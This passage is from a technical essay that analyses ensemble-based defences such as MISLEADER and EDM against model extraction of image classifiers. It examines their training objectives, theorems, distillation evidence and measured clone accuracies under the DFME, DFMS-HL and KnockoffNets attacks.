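- The surrogate answers (0.99, 0.01) and the clone gets only as far as (0.9, 0.1). The KL divergence between them is about 0.07, and the trained objective counts this as a small success. Yet the clone matches the teacher perfectly.

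The likely reason for the switch is that the new objective is easier to optimise. In the original, the surrogate affects the penalty only through the clone's training, so to improve the surrogate the provider would have to calculate how a small change in it alters the result of a whole training run. In the new version, the penalty depends directly on the surrogate's own answer, so the provider can improve the surrogate with an ordinary training step.

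The switch matters most if the attacker is good. Take the extreme case of an attacker who can imitate any surrogate exactly, so that $c = s$. The penalty in the trained objective is then zero whatever the surrogate does, and the provider is left with plain distillation. In the original objective the penalty becomes $\lambda\,U(s, t; Q)$, so the surrogate should agree with the teacher on honest users' images and disagree on the attacker's. That is EDM's idea again, and it works only if the two kinds of image differ. If they have the same distribution, the whole objective collapses to

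$$(1 - \lambda)\, U(t, s; P)$$

The provider's best strategy is to return the teacher's answers unchanged when $\lambda$ is below 1, and to contradict the teacher everywhere when $\lambda$ is above 1, though no customer would pay for those contradictory answers.

Real attackers copy a model imperfectly because their queries are limited and their training is inexact. But in the paper's experiments, the simulated clone has the same architecture as the surrogate it imitates, so a perfect copy exists in principle. MISLEADER's penalty can therefore help only by making the surrogate hard to learn in practice.

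### One pass through the training

Before training, the provider makes the altered copies of its images and sets up a fresh surrogate and a fresh simulated clone. It then repeats the following steps for every batch.

1. It draws some labelled training images and some altered images.
2. The surrogate and the clone both answer the altered images. The provider adjusts the clone to bring its answers closer to the surrogate's, and does this a fixed number of times while the surrogate stays as it is.
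3. The teacher and the surrogate both answer the unaltered images, and the provider computes the distillation loss, which is the weighted sum of cross-entropy and temperature-scaled KL divergence given earlier.
4. It measures again how far the clone is from the surrogate on the altered images, multiplies the result by $\lambda$ and subtracts it from the distillation loss.
5. It adjusts the surrogate once to lower the total, while the clone stays as it is.

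The simulated clone sees only the surrogate's answers, not the true labels. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* notes that real attackers mostly work this way too, because labels cost money.

Suppose that, for the picture from the first section, the teacher gives 90% for cat, 9% for dog and 1% for truck, while the surrogate gives 80%, 15% and 5%. The provider uses $T = 2$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, values chosen for easy arithmetic. The cross-entropy is 0.22 and the KL divergence, after multiplying by $T^2$, is 0.14, so the distillation loss is about 0.18. On a greyscale copy of the picture, the surrogate gives 70%, 20% and 10%, and the clone, after its training steps, gives 60%, 30% and 10%. The KL divergence from surrogate to clone is 0.03, and subtracting it from the distillation loss leaves a total loss of 0.15.

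The surrogate can lower this total by moving closer to the teacher on the original picture or away from the clone on the grey one. If it changes its answer on the grey picture to 80, 10 and 10, the clone's loss rises to 0.12 and the total drops to 0.06. The penalty only rewards the surrogate for differing from the clone's current answer. It doesn't make the surrogate wrong here, because the new answer is more confident in the correct class than the old one.

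In the next batch, the clone trains for more steps and adapts to the updated surrogate. The simulated attacker therefore always trains against a surrogate that is still changing, whereas a real attacker can train against the finished surrogates for as long as the budget lasts. A surrogate that its simulated clone never matches closely during training might still be easy to copy afterwards. Only training new clones against the finished surrogates can show whether it is.

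The factor $T^2$ matters more here than in ordinary distillation, because the provider has to balance three quantities (true labels, teacher and clone) instead of two. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, explain where it comes from. Let $z_i$ and $v_i$ be the student's and the teacher's logits for class $i$, both shifted so that they average zero over the $K$ classes. The slope of the soft-label loss with respect to $z_i$ is

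$$\frac{1}{T}\left(q_i^{(T)} - p_i^{(T)}\right) \;\approx\; \frac{z_i - v_i}{K\,T^2} \quad \text{for large } T$$

One factor of $1/T$ comes from dividing the logits by $T$. The other comes from high temperatures flattening both sets of probabilities, which shrinks the difference between them. *REDistill* (2026) describes temperatures of around 4 as standard. If the provider left out the correction at that temperature, the teacher's answers would count for roughly a sixteenth of what they should.

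The procedure also needs the teacher's training images and labels. *ADS-C* criticises defences that harden the teacher's own weights because they require retraining and the original data, which a provider may be unwilling or unable to use again. MISLEADER does not change the teacher, but it needs the same data to train the surrogates. For a company that built the teacher, the data is probably the smaller obstacle.

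### Three architectures and no diversity loss

The three surrogates in the paper's tests are standard image networks. ResNet18_8x has shortcuts that let signals skip layers, MobileNetV2 is a compact network for phones, and DenseNet121 feeds each layer's output to many later layers. The provider trains each surrogate separately, against its own simulated clone.

Training includes no comparison between surrogates and no counterpart to EDM's diversity loss. The surrogates differ only because of their different architectures and the chance variation between training runs.

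Distillation tends to reduce even that difference, since all three surrogates learn to imitate the same teacher. Hinton and colleagues showed how much a student can learn from its teacher in an experiment on handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained on the labels alone and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft answers.

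In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student at first misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its baseline score for the class 3 was far too low. When the researchers raised this one number, the student classified 98.6% of the threes correctly, even though its training images had included none. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

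A student can therefore copy the teacher's behaviour on inputs that the student was not trained on. Three students of one teacher will probably agree on unfamiliar images more often than three networks that share only their labels, as did the networks in the ordinary ensemble that gave little protection in Kariyappa and colleagues' tests.

Cheng and colleagues have a different reason for mixing architectures. They cite earlier work in which attackers had trouble copying a model whose architecture differed from the clone's. They also attacked their own surrogates one at a time, and the clones did best when their architecture matched the surrogate's. This supports the idea that a mismatch hurts the attacker, but it is weaker evidence for the ensemble, because the tests used single surrogates and an attacker who uses any of the three architectures matches one member of the ensemble.

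### The soft vote

When a query arrives, each surrogate returns its probabilities and the provider averages them class by class. Cheng and colleagues call this soft voting. For a picture with three possible classes, the surrogates might answer as follows:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18_8x | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
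| Average | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

All three surrogates rank class 1 first, as does their average, but they differ on which class comes second. MobileNetV2 ranks class 3 well above class 2, the other two rank class 2 higher, and the two classes are almost level in the average. In this example, averaging changes the ranking of the wrong classes more than any other part of the answer. The example does not show whether this makes the answers harder to learn from.

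Averaging can also select a different class than a majority vote. If two surrogates output (0.51, 0.49) and the third outputs (0.10, 0.90), class 1 wins the vote two to one. But the average is about (0.37, 0.63), because the third surrogate is much more confident than the other two, so the customer gets class 2. This also affects attackers who see only hard labels, since the hard label is the top class of the average.

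The resulting service has none of EDM's jumps between members, because an average of three continuous functions is continuous. Kariyappa and colleagues' explanation of why a clone should fail depends on those jumps, so it doesn't apply to this service.

The provider trains each surrogate against its own clone but serves the average of the surrogates, which is never trained against a clone. If one surrogate has learned to differ from its clone by giving an odd answer to some altered image, the other two may not share that answer, and averaging then shrinks the oddity to a third of its size. In the table, the 0.30 that MobileNetV2 gives to class 3 becomes 0.12 in the published answer. The ensemble could therefore undo part of what the penalty achieved for its members, but it could also add protection of its own. The objective doesn't determine which effect is larger.

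### What the two theorems establish

Cheng and colleagues prove two theorems and describe them as the first formal justification of a defence that makes no out-of-distribution assumption.

Theorem 1 is about sampling error. The provider wants a surrogate that does well on all images of the relevant kind, but has only $n$ of them to train on. Write $R_{\text{pop}}$ for the value of the min-max objective over the whole distribution and $R_{\text{emp}}$ for its value on the $n$ images. For simplicity, the theorem takes the attacker's images to have the same distribution as the training data. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

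$$\left| R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{emp}} \right| \;\le\; 2B\,\mathcal{R}_n + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$\mathcal{R}_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models could fit noise. Each of the $n$ images is randomly labelled $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $\mathcal{R}_n$ is how closely the best available function can match these labels, averaged over many random labellings. A class of simple functions matches them badly, so its value is near zero.

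The second term on the right is small in practice. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and 95% confidence, it is about $0.0055\,B$. The combined loss can range from $-\lambda B$ to $B$, so the usual proof would give $(1+\lambda)B$ in this term instead of $B$, but the term would still be small. The first term can be much larger. For functions with values between 0 and 1, a class flexible enough to match any sequence of coin flips has a complexity of about one half. The first term is then about $B$, as large as either loss can get, and the bound is almost useless to the provider. Large image networks can generally fit random labels, so the complexity here may well be that high.

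A finite $B$ is not guaranteed, because KL divergence grows without limit as one model's probability for a class approaches zero while the other's does not. Cheng and colleagues note that the assumption holds if the models' outputs are bounded. A provider could ensure this by keeping every probability at or above, say, one in a million, which would make $B$ about 13.8.

Even with a tight bound, the theorem would only establish that the objective has nearly the same value on new images as on the training images, not that this value is good for the provider. The bound covers every combination of surrogate and clone, including the case where both are exact copies of the teacher. Both losses are then zero on every image, so there is no sampling error even though the attacker has an exact copy of the teacher.

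Theorem 2 concerns data-free attacks. As Truong and colleagues set up the problem, the attacker wants a clone that matches the teacher on the teacher's own kind of images but has to train it on generated ones. The theorem limits how much the clone's loss can differ between the two. Let $P_g$ be the distribution of the generated images. Then

$$\Big|\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,\ell\big(t(x), c(x)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_g}\,\ell\big(t(x), c(x)\big) \Big| \;\le\; 2\rho M \, W_1(P, P_g)$$

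$M$ is the maximum rate at which either model's answer can change with the image, and $\rho$ is the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the answers. $W_1$, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance one would have to move the generated images to turn their distribution into that of the real ones.

The inequality follows almost directly from these definitions. Moving a generated image a distance $r$ onto a real one changes the teacher's answer and the clone's answer by at most $Mr$ each, so the loss between them changes by at most $2\rho M r$. Averaging over all the moves gives the right-hand side.

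Cheng and colleagues argue from this that an ensemble of different architectures may push the generated images further from the real ones, which would increase $W_1$ and make the attacker's job harder. But the theorem only gives an upper bound on the difference, and raising that bound doesn't force the clone's loss to rise. Suppose the clone's loss is 0.1 on generated images and the right-hand side is 0.5. Its loss on real images is then between 0 and 0.6. If the distance doubles, the range becomes 0 to 1.1, but the loss could still be 0.1 or lower.

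A clone can do well even when its training images are far from the real ones, as Truong and colleagues' clone of a house-number classifier did after training on pure noise. To show that distance harms the clone, a provider would need a lower bound on the clone's loss. The upper bound is more useful to the attacker, because it shows that a clone that matches the teacher on generated images will also match it on real ones if the two kinds of image are close enough.

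The inequality relates the teacher to the clone and includes neither an ensemble nor a surrogate, so it would hold unchanged if the provider answered every query with the teacher. Cheng and colleagues connect it to MISLEADER by suggesting, as intuition, that averaging different architectures increases $W_1$. The attacker has a good deal of control over this distance. DFME trains its generator on the disagreement between the clone and the model under attack, so the ensemble's answers influence which images it produces, but they could move those images either away from the real ones or towards them. An attacker who uses DFMS-HL can also keep the generated images close to a set of ordinary photographs, whatever the ensemble answers.

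## Whether a blurred target is harder to learn

EDM and MISLEADER both replace a single model with several, on the theory that a mixture is harder to copy. The papers describe this effect loosely. Guo and colleagues and Sanyal and colleagues both describe EDM's answers as random, although they are fixed for a given input. Cheng and colleagues expect surrogates with different architectures to "increase output variance", although MISLEADER returns only the average of the surrogates' outputs.

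How hard the mixture is to copy depends on how the provider combines its members. The provider can draw a member at random for each query, assign each image permanently to one member by a secret rule, or average all the members.

### A random member for every query

Neither design draws its members at random, but this is the case that words like "randomness" and "variance" fit best. Take one image and one class. Let $f_i$ be the probability that member $i$ gives to the class, $\bar f$ the mean over all $N$ members, and $c$ the clone's answer. If every member is equally likely to reply, the clone's expected squared error is

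$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c-f_i)^2 = (c-\bar f)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

This follows from writing $c - f_i$ as $(c-\bar f) + (\bar f - f_i)$ and squaring it. The cross terms cancel because the deviations from the mean add up to zero.

The last term is the members' variance, which doesn't depend on the clone's answer. More variance raises the attacker's training loss, but the best clone is still the one that answers with the mean.

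Suppose three members give a class probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.06. Measured against a member picked uniformly at random, a clone that answers 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.06, and one that copies the first member has an error of 0.15.

The same holds for cross-entropy, the loss that attackers are more likely to use. Cross-entropy is linear in the answers the clone trains on, so with $p_i$ for member $i$'s probability vector, $\bar p$ for the average and $q$ for the clone's vector,

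$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{CE}(q, p_i) = \mathrm{CE}(q, \bar p)$$

On average, then, training on the answers of random members is the same as training on their soft vote.

Random draws do make the attacker send more queries. In the example, one answer is typically off the mean by 0.245, and the average of 25 independent answers by about 0.05. The attacker can often manage with fewer queries, because each member always gives the same answer to the same image and there are only three different answers. After seeing all three, which takes 5.5 queries on average, the attacker can compute the mean exactly. Often the attacker doesn't need to repeat an image at all, because a clone trained on many similar images averages over them anyway.

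Repetition also works when the provider returns only hard labels. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, consider a two-class service that returns the wrong label with probability at most $\rho$, where $\rho$ is below one half for every possible input. Suppose an attacker could copy the noiseless model with $q$ queries and a failure probability of $\delta$. By asking each query repeatedly and taking the majority answer, the attacker can copy the noisy service with

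$$\frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}\; q \,\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

queries and a failure probability of $2\delta$. With $\rho = 0.4$, $q = 900$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that comes to about 1.8 million queries.

In practice, extraction took far fewer queries. The researchers copied a linear classifier of digits with 64 input features, and needed 900 queries when the service returned unaltered labels. When it flipped 40% of the labels at random, they needed 36,546 queries with an algorithm designed for noisy answers. At Amazon's price at the time, the cost rose from $0.09 to $3.65.

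The claim in the first section that extraction is inevitable for any reasonably accurate model is based on this work. The proposition is narrower, because it requires the service to be right more than half the time on every input. A service can be accurate for its customers and still be wrong most of the time on strange images, and the proof doesn't cover such a service.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also attacked a defence by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues that closely resembles drawing a random member. For every query, it draws a new linear classifier from a distribution of accurate ones. Two attacks that choose their own queries failed against it. They look for points near the boundary between the classes, where the drawn classifiers split almost evenly, so a majority vote gives little information.

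A cruder attack succeeded. The attacker queries random points, multiplies each by its label (+1 or −1) and adds up the results. The direction of the sum approximates that of the original classifier. The error in that direction was about 0.1 with up to 10,000 queries and about 0.001 with about 10 million, which would have cost $1,000 at the same price.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues still call input-dependent randomisation the most promising direction for a defence. That seems fair if the aim is to make copying expensive, since the cost of a very precise copy rose by several orders of magnitude. But this result is for two-class linear models, and the researchers leave the analysis of neural networks to future work.

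### A secret but fixed assignment

EDM blocks the simplest of these attacks because sending the same image again returns the same answer. The service is a fixed function, so a clone with enough capacity, trained on enough queries, could in principle reproduce it, including its jumps.

The jumps matter when the queries are sparse. If images differed in only one number between 0 and 1, the hash would cut that range into 100 equal stretches, and two members that answer 0.9 and 0.1 would serve alternate stretches. With ten queries at scattered points, the answers would look random, and a smooth clone would settle somewhere near 0.5. With 10,000 queries, every stretch would contain about 100 points, and a flexible clone could fit the whole pattern. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, so no practical number of queries covers the space that densely.

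Within such a budget, the clone ends up near a local average of the members. Neighbouring images take the place of repeated queries in the variance formula. The damage depends on how informative the local average is.

If five members each name a different class with certainty, their average prediction gives 0.2 to each of the five. This average may still help train a clone, because which classes get the 0.2 can change from picture to picture. Kariyappa and colleagues write that the average prediction of EDM's members is continuous and could potentially train an accurate clone. But the average is hard to measure from single answers. For any one of the five classes, a single answer is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.4 around a mean of 0.2, so the attacker would need 16 independent answers from the same neighbourhood to bring the standard error down to 0.1.

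On this account, much of EDM's protection depends on the attacker having too few queries, so a larger query budget should weaken it. When EDM's designers doubled the budget, the attack improved little, but their attacker had run out of new images.

The choice of hash also involves a trade-off. A hash that more reliably sends altered copies of an image to the same member also gives each member a larger area of the input space, so the clone has fewer jumps to learn.

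For CIFAR-10, the hash takes only about twenty values, and the network that computes it needs about 2.5% of the computation of one member. The complete service therefore consists of five ordinary classifiers and one very small one. A large clone could represent this service, although the larger clones in the designers' tests showed no sign of having learned to.

### A soft vote

MISLEADER's answers don't vary between repetitions either. The surrogates may differ a good deal, but the attacker sees only their average. Cheng and colleagues in fact give stability as a second reason for using an ensemble. They say ensembles reduce variance and noise, which makes predictions more stable for honest users, but the attacker gets the same predictions.

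The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a surrogate's answer to some image would vary with variance $\sigma^2$ if the provider trained it again from scratch, and let $r$ be the correlation between any two surrogates. The variance of the average of $N$ surrogates is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\big(1 + (N-1)\,r\big)$$

The variance of the surrogates' average is never more than $\sigma^2$, the variance of a single surrogate. With three surrogates and a correlation of 0.5, it is two thirds of $\sigma^2$. Surrogates distilled from one teacher may well be more correlated than that, in which case averaging reduces the variance less.

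The soft vote also can't change faster from image to image than its fastest-changing member, because the slope of an average is the average of the slopes. But it can have more bends. If three surrogates switch from "cat" to "dog" at three different points between two pictures, each makes one large jump and their average makes three smaller ones. Three small jumps might be harder for a clone to fit than one large one. This seems to be the best argument that the soft vote is harder to learn.

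The cross-entropy identity suggests that a blurred target is easier to learn. An attacker who gets each answer from a randomly drawn member has to collect many answers to estimate the members' average, while a soft vote gives that average in one query. Of the three ways to mix members, averaging requires the fewest queries from the attacker.

### What a perfect copy would be worth

However the provider mixes its members, there is a limit to what the mixing can achieve. Let $d(a,b)$ be the share of ordinary test images on which models $a$ and $b$ give different top answers, which is one minus their fidelity. Write $t$ for the teacher, $s$ for the service the provider runs in its place and $c$ for the clone. Wherever the clone and the teacher differ, either the clone differs from the service or the service differs from the teacher. Applying the same reasoning to the other pairs gives

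$$\big|\,d(c,s) - d(s,t)\,\big| \;\le\; d(c,t) \;\le\; d(c,s) + d(s,t)$$

If the clone reproduces every served answer, then $d(c,s) = 0$ and $d(c,t) = d(s,t)$, so the clone is exactly as faithful to the teacher as the service is. Suppose instead that the clone gives the service's top answer on 90% of the test images, and the service gives the teacher's top answer on 97%. The clone then gives the teacher's top answer on between 87% and 93%.

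A provider that wants to retain its customers has to keep $d(s,t)$ small on the kind of images they send. Any further loss for the attacker must come from the clone's failure to match the service. The clone may have had too few queries or unsuitable images to train on, or the attacker's network and training method may be unable to fit the function.

Such a failure can be large. *ADS-C* describes a defence that uses no ensemble and alters the probabilities to mislead a clone. It never changes the top class, so $d(s,t)$ is zero and a perfect copy would be as accurate as the teacher. In the designers' tests, clones trained on the altered probabilities still lost 17.4 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 29.6 on CIFAR-10, even though the attacker had images of the right kind.

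An attacker can avoid this damage by ignoring the probabilities and training on the top classes alone. This produced clones up to 29.7 points more accurate than training on the altered probabilities. An ensemble that mostly reshuffles the wrong classes, as in the earlier example of a soft vote, has the same weakness.

### Ensembles as teachers

Researchers have long distilled ensembles on purpose, because an ensemble is usually more accurate than a single network but takes several times as much computation to run. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) describes early work in which Bucilă and colleagues compressed ensembles of thousands of simple models into a single shallow network that did as well as the ensemble or better. Hinton and colleagues called that demonstration convincing, and *Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and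 Diversifying Perturbation* (2022) credits them with showing that distilling an ensemble is effective. The 2022 paper also lists later methods that make more use of the differences between members, for example by giving some teachers more weight than others. An attacker can't weight MISLEADER's members this way, because it doesn't publish their separate answers.

Given this record, averaging alone seems unlikely to protect a model. However, the students in such work usually have good training data, and researchers mostly judge them by accuracy rather than by how closely they match the teacher.

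Stanton and colleagues measured directly how closely a student matched its teacher, in experiments that resemble an attack on MISLEADER. The teacher was an ensemble that returned the average of its members' probabilities, and in the main experiments the student trained without true labels. But the student had the teacher's training images, and the teacher could be queried on every randomly altered version of them. On CIFAR-100, 300 passes over 50,000 images come to as many as 15 million queries, compared with 50,000 in the usual KnockoffNets test. The ensemble's members also shared one architecture and were not trained to resist copying.

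The table gives results for ImageNet, where teachers and students were ResNet-50 networks, and for IMDB, where they classified film reviews as positive or negative. Agreement is the student's fidelity to the ensemble on the test inputs. All figures except the number of members are percentages.

| Task | Members | Ensemble accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8 | 75.3 | 85.5 |
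| ImageNet | 3 | 76.4 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7 | 75.6 | 88.4 |
| IMDB | 1 | 79.4 | 80.4 | 86.5 |
| IMDB | 3 | 81.8 | 81.1 | 89.8 |
| IMDB | 5 | 82.2 | 81.2 | 90.8 |

Larger ensembles were easier for a student to match. This was also true on CIFAR-100, where agreement kept rising up to twelve members, although the student's accuracy barely improved after four. Stanton and colleagues had considered the opposite plausible, because more members might produce more complicated answers that a single student couldn't follow. They suggest that larger ensembles are easier to match because averaging smooths the scores of the unlikely classes.

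Part of the increase in agreement may reflect better accuracy, since two models that are right more often also agree more often. But on ImageNet, agreement rose by 2.9 points from one member to five, while the ensemble's accuracy rose by 1.9 points and the student's by 0.3. The KL divergence from ensemble to student also fell by about a third. So the extra bends introduced by averaging don't seem to have made the ensemble harder for these students to learn. Surrogates with different architectures, trained against a simulated clone, could still be harder to match.

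### Why students still match poorly

The same experiments also show how imperfect distillation is. When Stanton and colleagues distilled five ResNet-56 networks into a sixth on CIFAR-100, using ordinary flips and crops and a temperature of 4, the student agreed with the ensemble on 84.5% of the test images. The best method, which blended pairs of images, raised this to 86%. Even these figures overstate how much the student copied from the ensemble. As a control, the researchers trained students on a different ensemble, and these students often agreed with the first ensemble nearly as well. Much of the agreement evidently comes from good classifiers giving the same answers to easy images.

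Doubling the depth of the student's network added only two or three points of agreement, so limited capacity wasn't the main cause. More training images helped somewhat, but as the training set grew, it became harder to get the student to match the teacher even on the training images.

In a simplified test, a ResNet-20 had to copy another ResNet-20, so a perfect solution existed. The student agreed with its teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes over the data, and on 83% after 5,000. When the student started from a mixture of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random ones, agreement rose to almost 100%. With 25% teacher weights or less, training converged to a worse solution. The researchers conclude that the training procedure fails to find a good solution that the network can represent.

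An attacker doesn't have the teacher's weights and will run into the same difficulty, so providers have some reason to think a clone will never be exact. But this isn't a benefit of the ensemble, because the difficulty is at least as great with a single undefended teacher, and was greater on ImageNet.

A clone can disagree with its target without being less accurate. A student trained on a single ImageNet network disagreed with it on 14.5% of the test images but was slightly more accurate. That copy would satisfy a thief who wants an accurate model, but it would be less useful to an attacker who wants to study the target before attacking it.

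According to Stanton and colleagues, Beyer and colleagues, working at the same time, focused mainly on practical changes that raise the student's accuracy. Stanton and colleagues tried many of these changes, including longer training and showing the teacher and student the same altered image. The students became more accurate but still differed substantially from the teacher. Using the same altered images would also be expensive for an attacker, who has to pay for a new answer to every version.

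The choice of images mattered too. Mixing random noise or photographs of house numbers into the CIFAR-100 training data lowered both the student's accuracy and its agreement with the teacher. On an easier task, suitable extra images had the opposite effect. The researchers trained a small digit classifier on only 200 examples, which gave it about 85% accuracy, and trained an identical network to copy it. With the full MNIST training set and several hundred thousand additional handwritten characters, the copy agreed with the original on over 99% of the test images, including most of those the original got wrong.

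MISLEADER's training penalty rewards a surrogate when its simulated clone matches it poorly on altered images, but such a clone can still be a relatively good copy on ordinary images. Stanton and colleagues trained students on images altered with a combination of rotations, vertical flips and colour changes. A student with a single teacher matched that teacher on only 60% of these training images. Yet this combination produced better agreement on ordinary test images than other alterations on which students had matched the teacher more closely in training.

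### What a student loses from an ensemble

A student can match an ensemble's average fairly well and still fail to learn the differences between its members. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to the training images, which each member fits almost perfectly. The members' outputs on those images are therefore nearly identical, so the student sees hardly any disagreement to learn from.

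Stanton and colleagues found that some useful variation remains in those answers, but the student has to raise the temperature to benefit from it. At a temperature of 1, a student distilled from three ResNet-56 networks was no better than a student distilled from one. An attacker who receives full probabilities can also raise the temperature.

Nam and colleagues trained a student with four sub-networks that share most of their weights, each learning from one member of a four-member ensemble. On CIFAR-100 the ensemble was 82.52% accurate. The student reached 80.34% without a teacher and 80.51% with ordinary distillation, so distillation added almost nothing. When the researchers changed the training images very slightly, in directions that make the members' answers diverge, the student reached 81.88%. Its probability estimates also improved, from about as good as those of an ordinary ensemble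 of 1.6 networks to as good as those of 3.3.

This gives a provider little protection. An attacker whose clone misses all the diversity loses about two points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and less than half a point on CIFAR-10, along with some reliability in the probabilities. The attacker could probably also use the clone to create images that reveal disagreement, since Nam and colleagues computed the changes to their images on a network outside the ensemble and the members' answers still diverged.

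The student's size made a bigger difference. When the student had 1.5 million parameters and the ensemble 146 million, ordinary distillation gave 75.19% accuracy, about the same as training without a teacher, and the altered images raised it only to 76.03%. A clone that small can fail to learn much from an ensemble, but the attacker chooses the clone's size.

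## How much worse the clones become

Stanton and colleagues trained students to copy ensembles that had not been trained to resist copying. Cheng and colleagues attacked MISLEADER, which adds such training, and their measurements of the complete defence seem to be the only ones. The defence reduced the clone from one attack to little better than guessing, but the clone from another kept more than four fifths of its accuracy.

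### The experiments

The teacher for both CIFAR tasks is a ResNet34, a deeper relative of ResNet18_8x. It correctly classifies 94.91% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 76.71% of the CIFAR-100 test images. In the data-free attacks on these tasks, the clone is a ResNet18_8x, a MobileNetV2 or a DenseNet121, so it shares its architecture with one of the three surrogates. The results are averages over five runs.

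An attacker using DFME, the data-free attack that needs soft labels, gets 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, or 400 per image in the teacher's training set. On CIFAR-100 the attacker gets 200 million, or 4,000 per training image. At the Amazon price that Chandrasekaran and colleagues used, these queries would cost $2,000 and $20,000. The 50,000 queries of the usual KnockoffNets test would cost $5.

The table gives clone accuracy in per cent. The last column shows how much of the clone's accuracy above random guessing remains with the defence in place. Random guessing is right 10% of the time with ten classes and 1% of the time with a hundred.

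| Attack | Task and clone | Undefended | MISLEADER | Fall in points | Lead over guessing that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME, soft labels | CIFAR-10, ResNet18_8x | 87.36 | 40.70 | 46.7 | 40% |
| DFME, soft labels | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 75.23 | 39.82 | 35.4 | 46% |
| DFME, soft labels | CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 73.89 | 31.73 | 42.2 | 34% |
| DFME, soft labels | CIFAR-100, ResNet18_8x | 58.72 | 15.28 | 43.4 | 25% |
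| DFME, soft labels | MNIST | 98.76 | 11.81 | 87.0 | 2% |
| DFMS-HL, hard labels | CIFAR-10, ResNet18_8x | 84.67 | 71.04 | 13.6 | 82% |
| DFMS-HL, hard labels | CIFAR-100, ResNet18_8x | 72.57 | 55.82 | 16.8 | 77% |
| KnockoffNets, soft labels | MNIST | 90.18 | 40.35 | 49.8 | 38% |
| KnockoffNets, soft labels | CIFAR-10 | 85.39 | 54.85 | 30.5 | 59% |
| KnockoffNets, soft labels | CIFAR-100 | 53.04 | 28.76 | 24.3 | 53% |

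Cheng and colleagues report that clones extracted with DFME on CIFAR-10 lost 42 to 47 points of accuracy. That range leaves out the MobileNetV2 clone, which lost only 35 points.

### The collapse of the soft-label attack

On MNIST, the DFME clone reached 11.81% accuracy. A clone that labelled every image a "1" would do about as well, because 1,135 of the 10,000 test images show that digit. The KnockoffNets clone reached 40.35% on the same task, so the ensemble's answers evidently still contain usable information about digits that the DFME attacker failed to extract.

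DFME is easy to upset because the attacker has to estimate how the disagreement $L$ between clone and service changes as a picture $x$ changes. For each estimate, the attacker takes $m$ small steps of size $\delta$ in random directions $\mu_i$ and asks for an answer each time:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{L(x+\delta\mu_i) - L(x)}{\delta}\,\mu_i$$

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.001 and the disagreement goes from 0.5000 to 0.5002, so the estimated slope in that direction is 0.2. If a defence shifts either value by 0.0002, the estimate can double or vanish. A generator trained on bad estimates produces uninformative pictures, so the clone learns little from them.

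*Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) exploits this weakness with a single model. Its defence, MeCo, adds a small random disturbance to every incoming image before the model classifies it. A small extra network computes a suitable disturbance for each image, and the provider trains this network with the main model so that ordinary images still get correct answers. Two nearly identical images receive different disturbances, which spoils the comparison in the formula.

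MISLEADER has no such randomness, so if it disrupts the same step, it must do so through the answers themselves. The surrogates may be overconfident. If they give nearly all the probability to one class over wide areas of the input space, small changes to a picture hardly alter the answer, and the attacker's measurements contain little information about the service. The training penalty could encourage this, since a surrogate can move away from its simulated clone by becoming more confident. This is a guess, though, and accuracy figures can't confirm it.

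The next table shows how the ResNet18_8x clone fares against several defences. All rows except the last come from Wang and colleagues. The first three defences alter the probabilities after the model computes them. One alters them at random, while P-poison and GRAD search for the change that will most mislead a clone. Each may change the probabilities by a total of 1.0, equivalent to moving half of the probability to other classes.

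| Defence | DFME, CIFAR-10 | DFMS-HL, CIFAR-10 | DFME, CIFAR-100 | DFMS-HL, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.36 | 84.67 | 58.72 | 72.57 |
| Random perturbation | 84.28 | 84.02 | 41.69 | 72.43 |
| P-poison | 78.06 | 84.06 | 38.72 | 71.83 |
| GRAD | 79.33 | 84.28 | 39.07 | 71.89 |
| MeCo | 51.68 | 76.86 | 29.57 | 59.30 |
| MISLEADER | 40.70 | 71.04 | 15.28 | 55.82 |

Clone accuracy is lowest under MISLEADER in every column. But MeCo, which uses no ensemble, already lowers the DFME clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 36 points, so a drop of that size doesn't show that an ensemble caused it. Even untargeted random perturbation lowers clone accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 17 points.

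Data-free attacks with soft labels can also fail without any defence. Wang and colleagues tried an older one, MAZE, on the same undefended CIFAR-10 teacher, and the clone reached only 45.17%.

### Why the hard-label attack mostly survives

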